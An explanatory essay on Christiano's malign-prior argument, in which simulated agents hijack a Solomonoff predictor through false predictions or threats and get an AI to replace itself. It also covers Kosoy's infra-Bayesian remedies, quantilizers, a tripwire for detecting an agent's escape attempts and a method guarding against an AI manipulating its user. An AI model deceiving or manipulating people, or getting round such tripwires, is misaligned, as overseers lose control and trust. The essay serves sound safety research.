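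In the long-lived universe, nearly all observers with exactly your memories would be fluctuations. *Observations of wavefunction collapse and the retrospective application of the Born rule* (2020) reports that many physicists treat this as a reason to reject the world model. The simplest version of the argument is that we would probably be Boltzmann brains in such a universe, and we can see that we aren't. Carroll thinks this argument is inadequate, because a fluctuation with the right memories would also believe that it could see this. He objects instead that the model is "cognitively unstable", because anyone who accepts it must conclude that their knowledge of physics probably came from a random fluctuation, and then has no reason to accept the model.

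Page (2017) replies in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that ordinary statistics is enough. Suppose a person could make a billion possible observations, mostly chaotic, of which 1,000 are orderly. Each orderly observation has a probability of one in a thousand under a theory with only ordinary observers, and one in a billion under a theory dominated by fluctuations. Making one orderly observation therefore favours the ordinary theory by a factor of a million, so the fluctuation theory remains more probable only if it was more than a million times as plausible to begin with.

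Page's calculation treats our observation as a random draw from all the observations in the universe, which is a controversial step. Carroll describes an objection by the physicists Hartle and Srednicki. Suppose Jupiter has a 50% chance of housing a trillion intelligent creatures. If we treat ourselves as a random draw from all the minds in the solar system, the fact that we are human lowers that chance to less than 1%, even though nobody has looked for the creatures. To avoid such conclusions, Carroll compares only observers who have exactly the same data. This excludes the chaotic observations and removes Page's factor of a million, leaving only the instability.

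Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, argue that the standard reasoning for the hypothesis that we are fluctuations contradicts itself. We learned the laws of physics from records of past experiments. If those records are reliable, entropy was lower in the past and we are not fluctuations. If they are unreliable, we have no grounds for believing the laws that predict Boltzmann brains. Rovelli and Wolpert don't claim that this proves the hypothesis false.

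*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects the test altogether. It argues that the problem arises in any universe for a reasoner with no preference among hypotheses. On its account, observers with a prior over programs instead of physical states will regard themselves as ordinary, even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. The number of brains would then not be evidence against a world model.

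Physicists who accept the test can still keep our best model of the universe. Carroll, with Boddy and Pollack, has argued that empty space eventually settles into a quantum state in which nothing changes, so no brains form. The universe might also decay into a different state before any brains form. Each proposal changes either the laws or the duration in the world model, and either would reduce the expected count from exp(10^122) to practically zero. Carroll admits that the first proposal depends on unsettled questions about what happens inside a quantum state.

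### A low-entropy beginning

Most physicists assume that the universe began with very low entropy, rather than in equilibrium. This assumption, the Past Hypothesis, replaces the measure over all possible initial states with one confined to a tiny, highly ordered subset of them. It also avoids a problem that Richard Feynman found with Boltzmann's suggestion that our surroundings are a fluctuation. If they were, each new part of the sky should look disordered when we first examine it, and it doesn't.

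A low-entropy beginning makes attackers far more likely. In Carroll's short-lived universe, the expected number of brains at equilibrium is indistinguishable from zero. With a low-entropy beginning, the same volume and duration have already produced about 10^11 people, some of whom write malicious software. The argument that an attacker is too complex to arise by chance is therefore correct for a universe at equilibrium, but it doesn't apply to ours because attackers here didn't arise by blind chance.

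The universe's low-entropy beginning has little effect on the chance that a single bit flips, because a chip at a steady temperature is close enough to equilibrium for the barrier formula to work. The beginning matters mainly because it made the chip possible.

A low-entropy past also lets an attacker learn about its target. Records in such a world usually match what they record, and an attacker can steal a password. Carroll points out that a camera that forms by chance with a picture in its memory has almost certainly never been pointed at the scene in the picture. An attacker that formed by chance would have equally unfounded beliefs about its target. Its chance of knowing a 128-bit password would be about 3 × 10^-39, unless the fluctuation that formed it also happened to match the target.

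### What an agent can do from an average state

An agent faces the same limit as an attacker. In a comment on Flint's question about controlling a huge grid, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that under reversible laws the task "must be impossible on average". A law is reversible if every state has exactly one possible predecessor, as in the basic equations of classical and quantum mechanics. Under such laws, an agent can succeed only if its surroundings are special in some way, such as being mostly empty. Life's rules are not reversible, so this point doesn't settle Flint's question.

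A short derivation shows why. Reversible laws only shuffle the states of a finite system and never merge two into one. If every initial state is equally likely, every later state is equally likely too. Suppose that a share f of all states counts as success. Averaged over every possible program in the agent's place and all possible surroundings, the chance of success at any given moment is exactly f. If the program has m bits, there are 2^m possible programs, and even the best of them can't exceed 2^m times the average. Its chance of success is therefore at most

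2^m × f

In Flint's grid, the agent has 10^40 cells and must arrange 10^60 cells into a picture. Even if a tenth of the picture's cells could be wrong, f would be about 2^-(5.3 × 10^59). Multiplying by 2^(10^40) barely changes that, so under reversible laws no design could come close to the 1% success rate Flint asks for.

The same bound applies to attacks. If a share f of all states counts as an attack, no m-bit program can raise the chance of an attack at a given moment above 2^m × f. If a harmless program has exactly the average chance, f, the relative risk is at most 2^m. This is 1,024 for a ten-bit program but about 10^301 for a 1,000-bit program, so the bound places almost no limit on the risk from programs of realistic size.

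A commenter called Ben explained the limit in terms of fuel. To bring one part of the world into a known state, an agent has to scramble another part whose state it already knew. To blank a million random bits, for example, it has to move their randomness into at least a million bits of known, orderly storage. The agent can look for fuel in its surroundings, but it usually can't use the same material both as fuel and as the part it is trying to put in order. Oscar Cunningham suggested Critters, a reversible grid world, as a better place to study the question, and noted that a self-copying pattern there would need a supply of fuel.

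At equilibrium there is no fuel available, so an attacker that formed by chance could use only the fuel that formed along with it, which adds to the number of bits that have to be right. An attack that starts with a flipped bit in a valve controller can use the controller's motor and power source. But the motor and power source also depend on order that an average state doesn't contain, and at equilibrium a working controller would be almost as rare as its attacker.

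## Random programs as hypotheses about the world

When the laws are fixed and only the state is random, thermal noise has to put every part of an attacker in place. Suppose instead that the laws are random too, because coin flips determine a program that generates a whole world. If an attacker evolves inside that world, the program doesn't have to specify it directly, so a short program may be enough.

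Such worlds can matter even if nobody builds them. One theory of prediction treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the world and gives more weight to shorter ones. Paul Christiano has argued that agents inside these hypotheses could manipulate a predictor that follows the theory, and researchers still disagree about whether he is right.

### Weighting programs by length

Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence of observations will continue. A universal Turing machine fixes the language of the programs, and a simplicity prior gives each program of n bits a weight of 2^-n. The language has to mark where each program ends, or the weights could add up to more than 1. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the method directly on the chance of sampling each hypothesis. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that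 print it. To predict what follows 0101, the predictor drops every program that has printed something else, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed, adds actions. Each program now receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the programs that fit its experience so far.

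A predictor loses b bits when it gives the actual outcome a probability of 2^-b. If some K-bit program prints the true sequence, Solomonoff induction gives that whole sequence a probability of at least 2^-K, so its losses total at most K bits, however long the sequence is. In a world with an 800-bit description, its total loss is at most 800 bits.

The weights depend on the choice of programming language, and no program can compute them exactly. The usual replies are that predictors using different languages come to agree as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies are in tension, because the computable approximations don't always come to agree.

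### What an agent costs

A random program that produces an agent needs to specify only the laws and starting conditions from which the agent grows. Similarly, in a soup of random programs, only the seed of the replicators has to arise by chance.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, tries to estimate the length of a program that simulates intelligent life in Conway's Game of Life. The rules take six bytes in the most favourable programming language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in a box of 8 by 8 cells, or eight bytes, and two more bytes might specify which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which gives the program a weight of about 3 × 10^-39. By comparison, the probability of finding a given billion-cell pattern at one place in a random grid is about 10^-301,000,000. Xu's cautious range is 10 to 1,000 bytes, and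 even a 1,000-byte program has a weight of about 10^-2408.

The eight bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, because nobody has shown that any of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible patterns in an 8 by 8 box grows into something intelligent. The length of the rules, six bytes here, depends on the programming language. Xu also lists versions of 32, 39 and 96 bytes, and the 96-byte version has a weight about 10^216 times smaller than the six-byte one.

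The reduction in program length depends on growth. A short program could also fill a grid of 2^1,000,000,000 cells with the digits of pi, and if the digits behave like coin flips, the grid would contain about one copy of any given billion-cell agent. But specifying which of the 2^1,000,000,000 places holds the agent would take about a billion bits, roughly as many as specifying the agent's pattern directly. A program that picks out the agent can be short only if the agent is easy to locate, for instance because it has spread until it controls the cells that are easiest to specify.

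### The bridge rule

An honest hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where to find the predictor's observations in the modelled world and how to read them. The rule is necessary because the laws of physics describe fields and particles, while the predictor receives pixels from a camera.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan, Kosoy argues that this rule can be far more complicated than the physics. It has to pick out one camera on one planet and translate quantum fields into brightness values. The laws of physics don't single out that camera over a clump of dust in outer space, so the hypothesis needs extra bits to specify it.

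Kosoy illustrates this problem with the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera. A physicist would find the theory "physics changes as soon as every pixel goes black" absurd, because it makes the laws of nature depend on one towel. For AIXI, the theory is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, because "every pixel is black" is a simple statement about its observations. Kosoy calls such agents Cartesian because they treat themselves as separate from the world they observe.

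### How agents inside a hypothesis could take control

Christiano's argument, which Xu sets out at length, goes as follows:

1. Some short programs generate universes in which agents evolve and come to control much of what happens.
2. The agents discover that their physics has a short description. They conclude that anyone who uses Solomonoff induction gives their universe a fair amount of weight.
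3. To make predictions, a program must read them from somewhere in its universe, such as one cell at regular intervals. The agents look for output channels with short descriptions and take control of them.
4. They simulate other universes until they find a predictor that is about to guide an important decision. They then write that predictor's past observations into the channel.
5. Their universe, read through this channel, now matches everything the predictor has seen. If it has a shorter description than the honest hypothesis, it dominates the predictor's beliefs.
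6. At the important moment, the agents write a false prediction that serves their own goals.

Nothing travels between universes. The predictor itself works out what the attackers would write, because their universe is one of its hypotheses.

In Kosoy's version of the last step, the attackers predict that something wonderful will happen if an AI replaces itself with a program they designed, and something terrible if it doesn't. The AI obeys, and the wonderful thing doesn't happen. This refutes the hypothesis, but the AI has already been replaced and can't learn from it. With an agent like AIXI, the attackers can also rely on threats alone, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the threat was real.

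Xu uses an invented programming language to explain why going through another universe could be the shorter route. The language is Python with one change: every letter and digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and pass it to exec. Any safety feature of the outer language is then useless, because the shortest programs all bypass it.

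A program that contains only laws and a starting state can predict correctly for a long time and then lie, because agents evolve within it and decide to lie. Their lying doesn't have to be written into the program, just as human deceit didn't have to be written into the laws of physics. One early objection was that a program that eventually lies must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly, which would be true if the program contained an instruction to lie.

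### An example with invented lengths

Leaving aside for the moment how the attackers choose their target, they win if their universe and its channels take fewer bits to describe than the true universe and its bridge rule. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Hypothesis | Laws and starting state | Channels or bridge rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' universe | 400 bits | 100 bits | 500 bits |
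| True universe | 500 bits | 300 bits | 800 bits |

The attackers' hypothesis is 300 bits shorter than the true one, so the odds in its favour are 2^300 to 1, or about 2 × 10^90 to 1. More data doesn't change these odds as long as both hypotheses predict the same observations. If the attackers' channels took 400 bits instead of 100, the two hypotheses would be equally long. At 450 bits, the odds would be about 10^15 to 1 in favour of the true one. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy suggests that a simpler bridge rule might shorten the attackers' hypothesis by a hundred bits, which would change the odds by a factor of about 10^30. Nobody has measured any of these lengths, and an error of ten bits in any of them changes the odds about a thousandfold.

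These odds describe what the predictor believes. If they should also describe what we believe, then the predictor has been reasonable and there has been no attack. Kosoy answers that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning. An AI that will shape the future is in a special position, and a simulation would explain why. A milkmaid in the same world has the same evidence about physics, but no such reason to think that anyone is simulating her. Two careful reasoners shouldn't disagree merely because they are in different positions, so Kosoy blames the disagreement on the Cartesian point of view.

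### Few attackers and many targets

The example assumes that the attackers are all aiming at this one predictor, but there are far fewer simple universes than complicated targets. There are fewer than 2^501 programs of up to 500 bits, and 2^800 strings of 800 bits. If each program prints one sequence, fewer than one in 2^299 of the 800-bit targets can have an attacker with a program that short. A reviewer of Xu's post compared this to the pigeonhole principle and complained that none of the replies tried to count the programs or the targets.

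The main reply is that attackers can ignore nearly all targets and concentrate on predictions that guide important decisions, since they gain nothing from fooling a predictor whose output nobody uses.

A short derivation shows how much this has to save them. Suppose that the predictions worth attacking carry a share 2^-s of the total weight of honest hypotheses. The attackers pick targets in proportion to that weight but skip all the rest. This raises the chance that they serve a particular worthwhile target, whose honest description takes 800 bits, from 2^-800 to 2^-(800 − s). Their hypothesis, with its 500 bits, then has a weight for that target of

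2^-(500 + 800 − s)

against 2^-800 for the true hypothesis. The 800 cancels, so the attackers win only if s is greater than 500. In general, they win if the description of their universe and channels is shorter than s. The complexity of the target's own world drops out, which answers the objection that complicated targets are too numerous. What matters is how rare worthwhile targets are among everything that a predictor might have to predict.

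Xu's post contains two very different figures for this rarity. One is a guess that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a language that suits the attackers, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which together make s about 30 to 40 bits. That is far less than the 128 bits of the Game of Life example. The other is an estimate that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that somebody is using the prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision. That would make s about eight million bits, a thousand times more than even a 1,000-byte universe. The second figure is closer to what the derivation needs, because it includes everything that has to happen before a predictor using such a prior exists, while the first compares only predictors that already use one. But the second is also a much looser guess, and Xu acknowledges that the reasoning behind it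 has "some cart-horse issues".

However, if a program of d bits could pick out important predictions directly, without any attackers, s could not be much larger than d, because that program alone would give those predictions a share of about 2^-d. The argument therefore needs an evolving universe full of schemers to be a shorter description of "predictions worth attacking" than any direct description. Supporters find this plausible because evolution takes few bits to start and the agents then work out for themselves which predictions are worth attacking, but they have not yet supplied the real numbers the reviewer requested.

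Another reply is that one attacker can target many universes without choosing among them. Alexander Appel, who works with Kosoy, describes attackers who watch one simple spot in their own universe for incoming data and write their answers to another simple spot. A commenter suggested that such attackers could identify each universe from its data and tailor their answers to it. They could do this only for universes that are not too hard to compute, since no computable universe can contain a true Solomonoff predictor.

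The input gives the attackers only limited help. In pure Solomonoff induction, programs receive no input. In AIXI they receive the agent's actions, but those actions depend only on the agent's own design and on observations that the program has already had to print. The attackers can therefore learn from the input which agent they face, but nothing new about its world. Input would help them much more against a predictor that is given a question and has to predict only the answer, because they could then identify the target from the question without adding to the program's description length.

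### Can the attackers find the right channel?

The attackers don't know how the program that contains them produces its output. One critic imagined a machine with 80 instructions for its output, each of which can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even if the attackers know everything else about their physics, they have to guess among 3^80 possibilities, which lowers their chance of being right by about 127 bits, or a factor of 2^127. Intelligence doesn't help, because no evidence inside their universe bears on the answer.

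Christiano responds that the honest hypothesis has the same problem in a worse form. No simple output rule happens to read the pixels of a camera on Earth. Nobody built the camera with such rules in mind, whereas the attackers can write to many channels at once, such as huge arrangements of matter, the highest-energy events in their universe, or an enormous number of cameras. They can also ignore every rule that produces only garbage. He thinks this advantage is very large, although he concedes that it helps the honest hypothesis that a camera on the early Earth comes sooner, when less else is going on.

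There is a similar dispute about when reading starts. The simplest way to read a cell starts at the first step, long before any agents exist to control it. Xu replies that an honest hypothesis also has to start reading late, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions. One such number is 10^100, but a typical number of that size takes about 332 bits to describe, so attackers who need one exact late moment could lose their whole lead in the example.

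Rival attackers that push a decision in opposite directions might also cancel each other out. But weights halve with each extra bit, so the simplest interested universe may outweigh all the others combined. Xu adds that a hundred equally simple universes could each make an attempt with a probability of 1%. Each would lose fewer than seven bits of weight, and they would avoid most of the conflict.

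### Does enough data remove them?

A second reviewer of Xu's post cited the guarantee on total losses. With enough data, Solomonoff induction does as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents that sacrifice accuracy for influence must eventually lose that influence. The reviewer noted that the guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor or reacts to its predictions, since such a world isn't computable. On this view, the danger comes from how a predictor is embedded in its surroundings, and a better theory of that would also remove the attackers.

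A commenter replied that attackers can wait for a decision on which the predictor won't get feedback in time. With the invented figures, the predictor gives the truth a probability of about 2^-300 when the attackers lie, so it loses about 300 bits. This is within the guarantee, which allows a loss of up to 800 bits. The predictor then relies on the true hypothesis and predicts well from then on, but that doesn't help if the decision was irreversible.

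The same dispute came up again in 2025 over a computable version of the method. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, one commenter proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. A predictor restricted this way has a similar bound on its total losses, at least compared with programs that run fast enough. Another commenter replied that agents inside a hypothesis can stay well within such a bound and time their few false predictions carefully, and offered perhaps $400 for a convincing explanation of why the bound would rule them out.

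### The cost of computing the attackers

No real computer can run a program that simulates a universe, and Solomonoff induction ignores running time. Xu discusses the speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs for 10^120 steps gets a penalty of about 399 bits. That would more than cancel the attackers' 300-bit advantage if the honest program were fast, but an honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning is slow too. As a commenter on Wyeth's post noted, a limit on running time will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The remaining hypotheses are shortcuts and approximations, and the lengths of programs that simulate whole universes no longer determine which of them gets the most weight.

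The attackers need computing power too, since they must simulate other universes in enough detail to copy a predictor's observations. Xu replies that they can spread this computation over many targets, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. If the predictor is only an approximation, its rough model of the attackers also has to contain their even rougher model of it, and so on. It isn't clear whether the resulting predictions would settle on anything definite.

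Kosoy thinks the problem remains even when computing power is limited. In a review of Xu's post, she argues that a predictor can reason about what the attackers would probably do without simulating them step by step, as people reason about foreign governments. She lists three conditions for the attack: a preference for simple explanations, a Cartesian point of view, and enough reasoning power to work out which kinds of universe produce which kinds of agent. She says that any capable agent needs the preference for simple explanations, and that it would be dangerous to rely on the agent lacking the reasoning power, which leaves the Cartesian point of view as the condition to change.

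### How serious is it?

LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the question from 2018 to 2025, and they take different positions. Charlie Steiner accepted in 2022 that the prior is malign but added, "It's not a big deal." David Matolcsi wrote in 2024 that the argument is a special case of a simpler one. A commenter who defended the argument on Xu's post also doubted that it matters much in realistic cases. The commenter thought the problem arises only when a predictor is much weaker than the agents in its hypotheses, and that designers should avoid that situation for other reasons.

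Wyeth was sceptical at first because he thought that Solomonoff induction was simply reasoning correctly. He partly changed his mind when he saw that it does not assume it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it would assign a low probability to being in a robot. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so this low probability is a mistake, which attackers can exploit. Wyeth compares the resulting argument to one for intelligent design: it is so unlikely that I am a thinking being instead of a rock that a thinking being must have put me here, and I should do what it wants.

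His post also discusses a comparison by Wei Dai. Suppose the attackers' universe has the same laws as the target's but different starting conditions, and the attackers rebuild the target's planet a trillion times. Pointing to any one of the copies might then take about as many bits as pointing to the original. Whether the number of copies matters depends on the bridge rule. If the rule gives a location by its coordinates, a trillion correct locations together save about 40 bits. If the attackers have already put one copy at the address with the shortest description, the others add very little.

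Wyeth grants the attackers one advantage. They care only about decision makers, so their program can leave out most of the information needed to locate an inhabited planet. But he says their universe must be simple, evolve life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit. The target's world must also be computable, and the predictor in it must be able to reason about the attackers. Even then, he expects the predictor to gradually assign them less probability as important moments pass without any intervention. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

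Other commenters on his post doubted that believing in attackers would help the predictor decide what to do. They argued that if simulators with every possible goal exist, a predictor that learns it is in a simulation still learns nothing about what the simulators want. Wyeth replied that the simulators' goals might still have something in common. Another commenter thought that an agent could make itself immune by refusing to give in, since attackers gain nothing by simulating an agent that ignores them. The objection to this is that the attackers' claims appear to the agent as its own beliefs about what will happen, rather than as threats, and it has no other beliefs to act on.

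All sides agree that the agent's own program creates this risk. A valve controller that never consults such a prior can't suffer the attack, so its risk is zero, and the ratio of a Solomonoff predictor's risk to the controller's is undefined. Xu suggests that designers could also protect an agent through their choice of prior. They might use precise historical data to select the programming language, so that attackers would have to simulate that history in detail before they knew the prior's weights. If everyone everywhere refused to make important decisions with the prior, nobody would have a reason to attack it.

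### Removing the bridge rule

The attackers' advantage in the example comes mostly from the bridge rule, so Kosoy and Appel set out to remove that rule. Their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes the world from outside instead of from the agent's point of view. A single hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of every program the agent might care about. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe runs.

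As Kosoy explained to Filan, the agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. The agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there, so a hypothesis doesn't need a separate description of where the agent's camera is. The agent can more or less ignore any universe that never runs the code, because it doesn't exist there.

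The agent is "infra-Bayesian", which means that it uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each plan by the distribution under which the plan does worst. It needs a set because it is part of the world and can't hold a complete model of something larger than itself. It must also be uncertain about the results of programs. Otherwise, every universe would count as running 2 + 2, since the answer is always 4, and the question of what a universe runs would be trivial.

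In the invented example, the change shortens the true hypothesis by 300 bits, to 500, and the attackers' hypothesis by at most 100 bits, to 400. With the full 100-bit reduction, the attackers' universe is still about 10^30 times as probable, but only because the example gave it simpler laws. In Wei Dai's case, where both universes have 500-bit laws, the attackers' advantage falls from a factor of 2^200 to nothing.

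Kosoy claims only that malign hypotheses would lose their astronomical advantage, and she expects some to survive. An AI could then use a simple safeguard, such as acting only when all the reasonably probable hypotheses agree. A critic answered that this works only if the true hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign one, because nobody can set the probability threshold much below one in a billion. The critic doubted that physicalism alone would bring the two that close. Kosoy replied by asking what the attackers' universe could explain about our laws of physics that the laws themselves don't. If it did explain something, such as the exact value of a physical constant, she thinks the AI would be right to take the simulation seriously.

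The theory has a strange consequence called the monotonicity principle. An agent that follows the theory can never prefer a universe that runs fewer computations, other things being equal. The destruction of everything is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and adding another world can't make things worse, however much suffering it contains. Most people disagree, and Kosoy has said that every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically odd. She has also conjectured, but not proved, that two such agents in the same universe must come to the same beliefs, which is the result that would matter most here.

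### Making complicated bridge rules cheap

Kosoy has sketched a second remedy, which keeps the bridge rule but no longer penalizes its length. Each hypothesis has two parts. A random program, weighted by length as before, supplies the physics. A random finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, then serves as the bridge rule, converting the program's output into observations. The number of states comes from a distribution with a very high average, so large automata are common. The prior therefore favors physics with a short description, even if it takes a long time to compute, and bridge rules that are easy to compute, even if they take a long time to describe.

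Every hypothesis now has a large allowance for its bridge rule, so attackers gain little by offering a simpler rule. Kosoy notes that the new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor. Theorists usually ignore such factors, but this one matters because the attackers' whole advantage is also a constant factor.

A hypothesis could move everything into the allowance by using a trivial program that runs all other programs in turn and leaving the automaton to pick out the output of one of them. Kosoy calculates that this is less probable than writing the program out directly. To select a program of n bits, about n of the automaton's random connections have to be right, and if the automaton has m states, each connection has roughly a one in m chance of being right. For a 100-bit program and an automaton of 1,000 states, the probability is about 10^-300, compared with about 10^-30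 for writing the program out directly.

The critic's deeper worry was that bridge rules are only one known flaw in the prior, and that attackers far more capable than the designers would look for any flaw that remained. Other known flaws are the choice of language and the failure to give extra weight to situations where important decisions happen. Kosoy expects most such flaws to be harmless. A prior with an arbitrary bias favours universes that share the bias, and the agents who evolve there will tend to share it too. They would then aim at targets that fit the bias, but for such a target the bias would raise the prior probability of the true hypothesis as much as that of the attackers' hypothesis.

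## An agent that selects among random plans

Attackers inside a hypothesis act through the agent's predictions, so they can't harm an agent that never acts on such predictions. But an agent's program also affects the chance of an attack in more ordinary ways. It determines which bit strings are exploits. It may search through random plans and pick one that chance alone would almost never have produced. Its computation can also disturb the physical hardware it runs on. The program's relative risk measures the combined effect.

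### Which strings are exploits

Whether a string of bits is dangerous depends on the system that receives it. A string that opens a valve on one controller may only produce an error message on another. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of research towards a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, includes a game with short rules in which an agent types a password of n bits into a terminal. The right password leads to a reward, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. An agent that knows the password needs about n steps, but one that doesn't needs on the order of 2^n attempts, because the terminal doesn't show which bits were right.

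An agent's program can set a password of this kind without anyone intending it. Suppose a controller opens its valve whenever it receives one particular 20-bit message. A random message has about a one in a million chance of opening it. If an engineer changes the code so that a different 20-bit message opens the valve, the chance stays the same, because it depends only on the number and length of the messages that work. The change does affect an attacker who has learned the original message.

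Identical copies of a program share the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 controllers each open a valve in response to one particular 20-bit message, and all of them receive the same random message. If they run identical code, there is about a one in a million chance that every valve opens. If each controller responds to a different message, there is about a one in 1,000 chance that exactly one valve opens. The average number of open valves is the same, but only the identical controllers can all fail at once. If each controller receives its own random message instead, identical code is no more dangerous than varied code.

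Repeated runs of one program raise the same issue. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a collection of research notes, Kosoy describes an AI that simulates the same period of a person's work many times, passing written notes from each cycle to the next. Suppose each cycle has a 0.1% chance that a hostile AI takes over inside the simulation. If the cycles are independent, the chance of at least one takeover in 1,000 cycles is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (Kosoy gives 37%, which is the chance of no takeover.) But if the AI already knows whether such an attack would succeed, every cycle has the same outcome, and the total risk stays at 0.1%. Kosoy therefore recommends giving the AI more information about the outside world.

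### Choosing from the top of a distribution

Many agents generate candidate plans, score them and carry out the one with the highest score. The score usually measures what the designers want only imperfectly, so a harmful plan can score very well. Even if random plans are almost never harmful, choosing the highest-scoring one can make harm likely.

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits this effect. It works as follows:

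1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan before any selection. This might be how often a person would choose each plan.
2. It ranks the plans by score.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring plans that together have probability q in the base distribution.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like an agent that always takes the best plan.

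The limit on the risk follows from the last step. The plans that remain have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. All other plans get a probability of zero. (If a plan falls across the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If some kind of event has probability p under the base distribution, its probability under the quantilizer is at most

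p / q

For p = 10^-9 and q = 10^-3, this limit is 10^-6. The probability reaches it only if every plan that leads to the event is in the top thousandth. If harm is unrelated to the score, the probability stays at 10^-9, and if no harmful plan is in the top thousandth, it falls to zero.

Selection with q = 10^-3 can offset at most about ten bits of description length. If the plans are random bit strings and an attack requires 40 bits to have particular values, selection makes an attack at most about as likely as a 30-bit pattern would be without selection.

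A quantilizer raises no plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q over the base distribution, so it can't raise the expected damage of any kind by more than that factor, even if nobody has listed that kind of damage in advance. But the bound is only useful if harmful plans are rare enough in the base distribution. If a fraction p = 1% of base plans are harmful and q = 10^-3, the bound on the chance of choosing a harmful plan is p/q = 10, which rules nothing out because a probability is never more than 1.

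A full maximiser always chooses the plan with the highest score, however improbable that plan was initially. If the plan is harmful, its probability rises from p to 1, a factor of 1/p. That factor is a billion for p = 10^-9 and 10^300 for p = 10^-300, so no fixed number limits the increase. Such an agent can find the action that causes an accident with the least effort, as can a person who deliberately turns a valve.

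Agents that draw k random plans and carry out the highest-scoring one fall in between. The chance that at least one of the k plans is harmful is at most k × p, so k plays the same role as N, the number of trials. The table gives the risk for p = 10^-9 when harmful plans outscore all others.

| How the agent chooses | Probability of a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| One random plan | 10^-9 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 10^-8 |
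| Quantilizer with q = 10^-3 | 10^-6 |
| Best of a million random plans | 10^-3 |
| Best of ten billion random plans | 99.995% |
| Full maximiser | 1 |

Selection can therefore produce an attack even if chance almost never would. Kosoy has conjectured that the average intelligence of randomly drawn ways of acting is at most roughly proportional to the complexity of the process that draws them. Here, a way of acting is intelligent if anything that performs equally well must be much more complex than the goal and beliefs behind it. If true, the conjecture would support the argument that attackers are too complex to arise by chance, at least from simple sources. But the complexity of a process can include its computing time, so the limit on average intelligence may be higher for a program that runs a long search than for a source that draws plans blindly.

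### How much selection is safe?

Designers may not know which value of q lets the agent complete the task without allowing an attack. Kosoy suggests letting the agent find this value by starting with weak selection and strengthening it until the agent's average performance reaches a set goal. This works if the intended solution is easier to find than any attack.

Suppose one base plan in 10,000 does the job properly, and one in 10 billion reaches the goal through an attack. The agent can stop near q = 10^-4, where the chance of an attack is at most about one in a million. But if the computer's security is poor and one plan in 1,000 is an attack, the agent will probably find an attack before it finds the intended solution. Better security helps even if it couldn't stop a superintelligent attacker, because it only has to stop the attacks available at the level of selection the task requires.

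The proposal also includes a trap in case the designers have misjudged the difficulty. If the agent isn't supposed to have Internet access, the designers can give it full reward for sending a harmless message to a particular Internet address. Sending the message should be harder than the intended task but easier than a real attack. If the agent sends it before learning to do the task, the designers know that their security is too weak. The agent then has full reward and no reason to prefer one action over another, so it chooses its remaining actions at random from the base distribution.

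### Steering a person's work towards success

Kosoy has also used quantilizers to design an AI that helps its user. The design starts from the Hippocratic principle, which requires the AI to do at least as well as the user would have done alone, judged by the user's beliefs.

The formal version calculates a shortfall for every universe the AI considers possible. The shortfall is the value the user would have achieved alone minus the value achieved with the AI, or zero if the AI did better. The average shortfall must be below some small limit whenever one measures it. Gains in one universe can't make up for losses in another. For example, an AI that gains ten units in half the universes and loses ten in the other half breaks even on average, but its average shortfall is five.

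The AI and the user share controls, and the AI decides at each step whether to act or let the user act. It could satisfy the principle by never acting. Letting the user go first also protects against irreversible mistakes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two actions, each of which leads to a state that the agent can never leave. One state is better than the other, but which action leads to it depends on the world. The agent can't learn this by trial and error, because it can't undo its first action.

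Kosoy proposed Hippocratic timeline-driven learning to do better than always deferring. The user works on a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against hostile AI, and keeps reporting a timeline of their chances of having succeeded or failed by each future date if they carry on alone. The AI learns how the user tends to act and report, and quantilizes over short stretches of the user's likely behaviour, favouring those that end with a better reported chance of success.

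The AI could improve the report without improving the work, for example by manipulating the user or tampering with the input. Under this method, any such corruption counts as failure. If the user's own behaviour would lead to corruption with probability ε, and the AI chooses from the top fraction q of that behaviour, the chance of corruption is at most ε/q.

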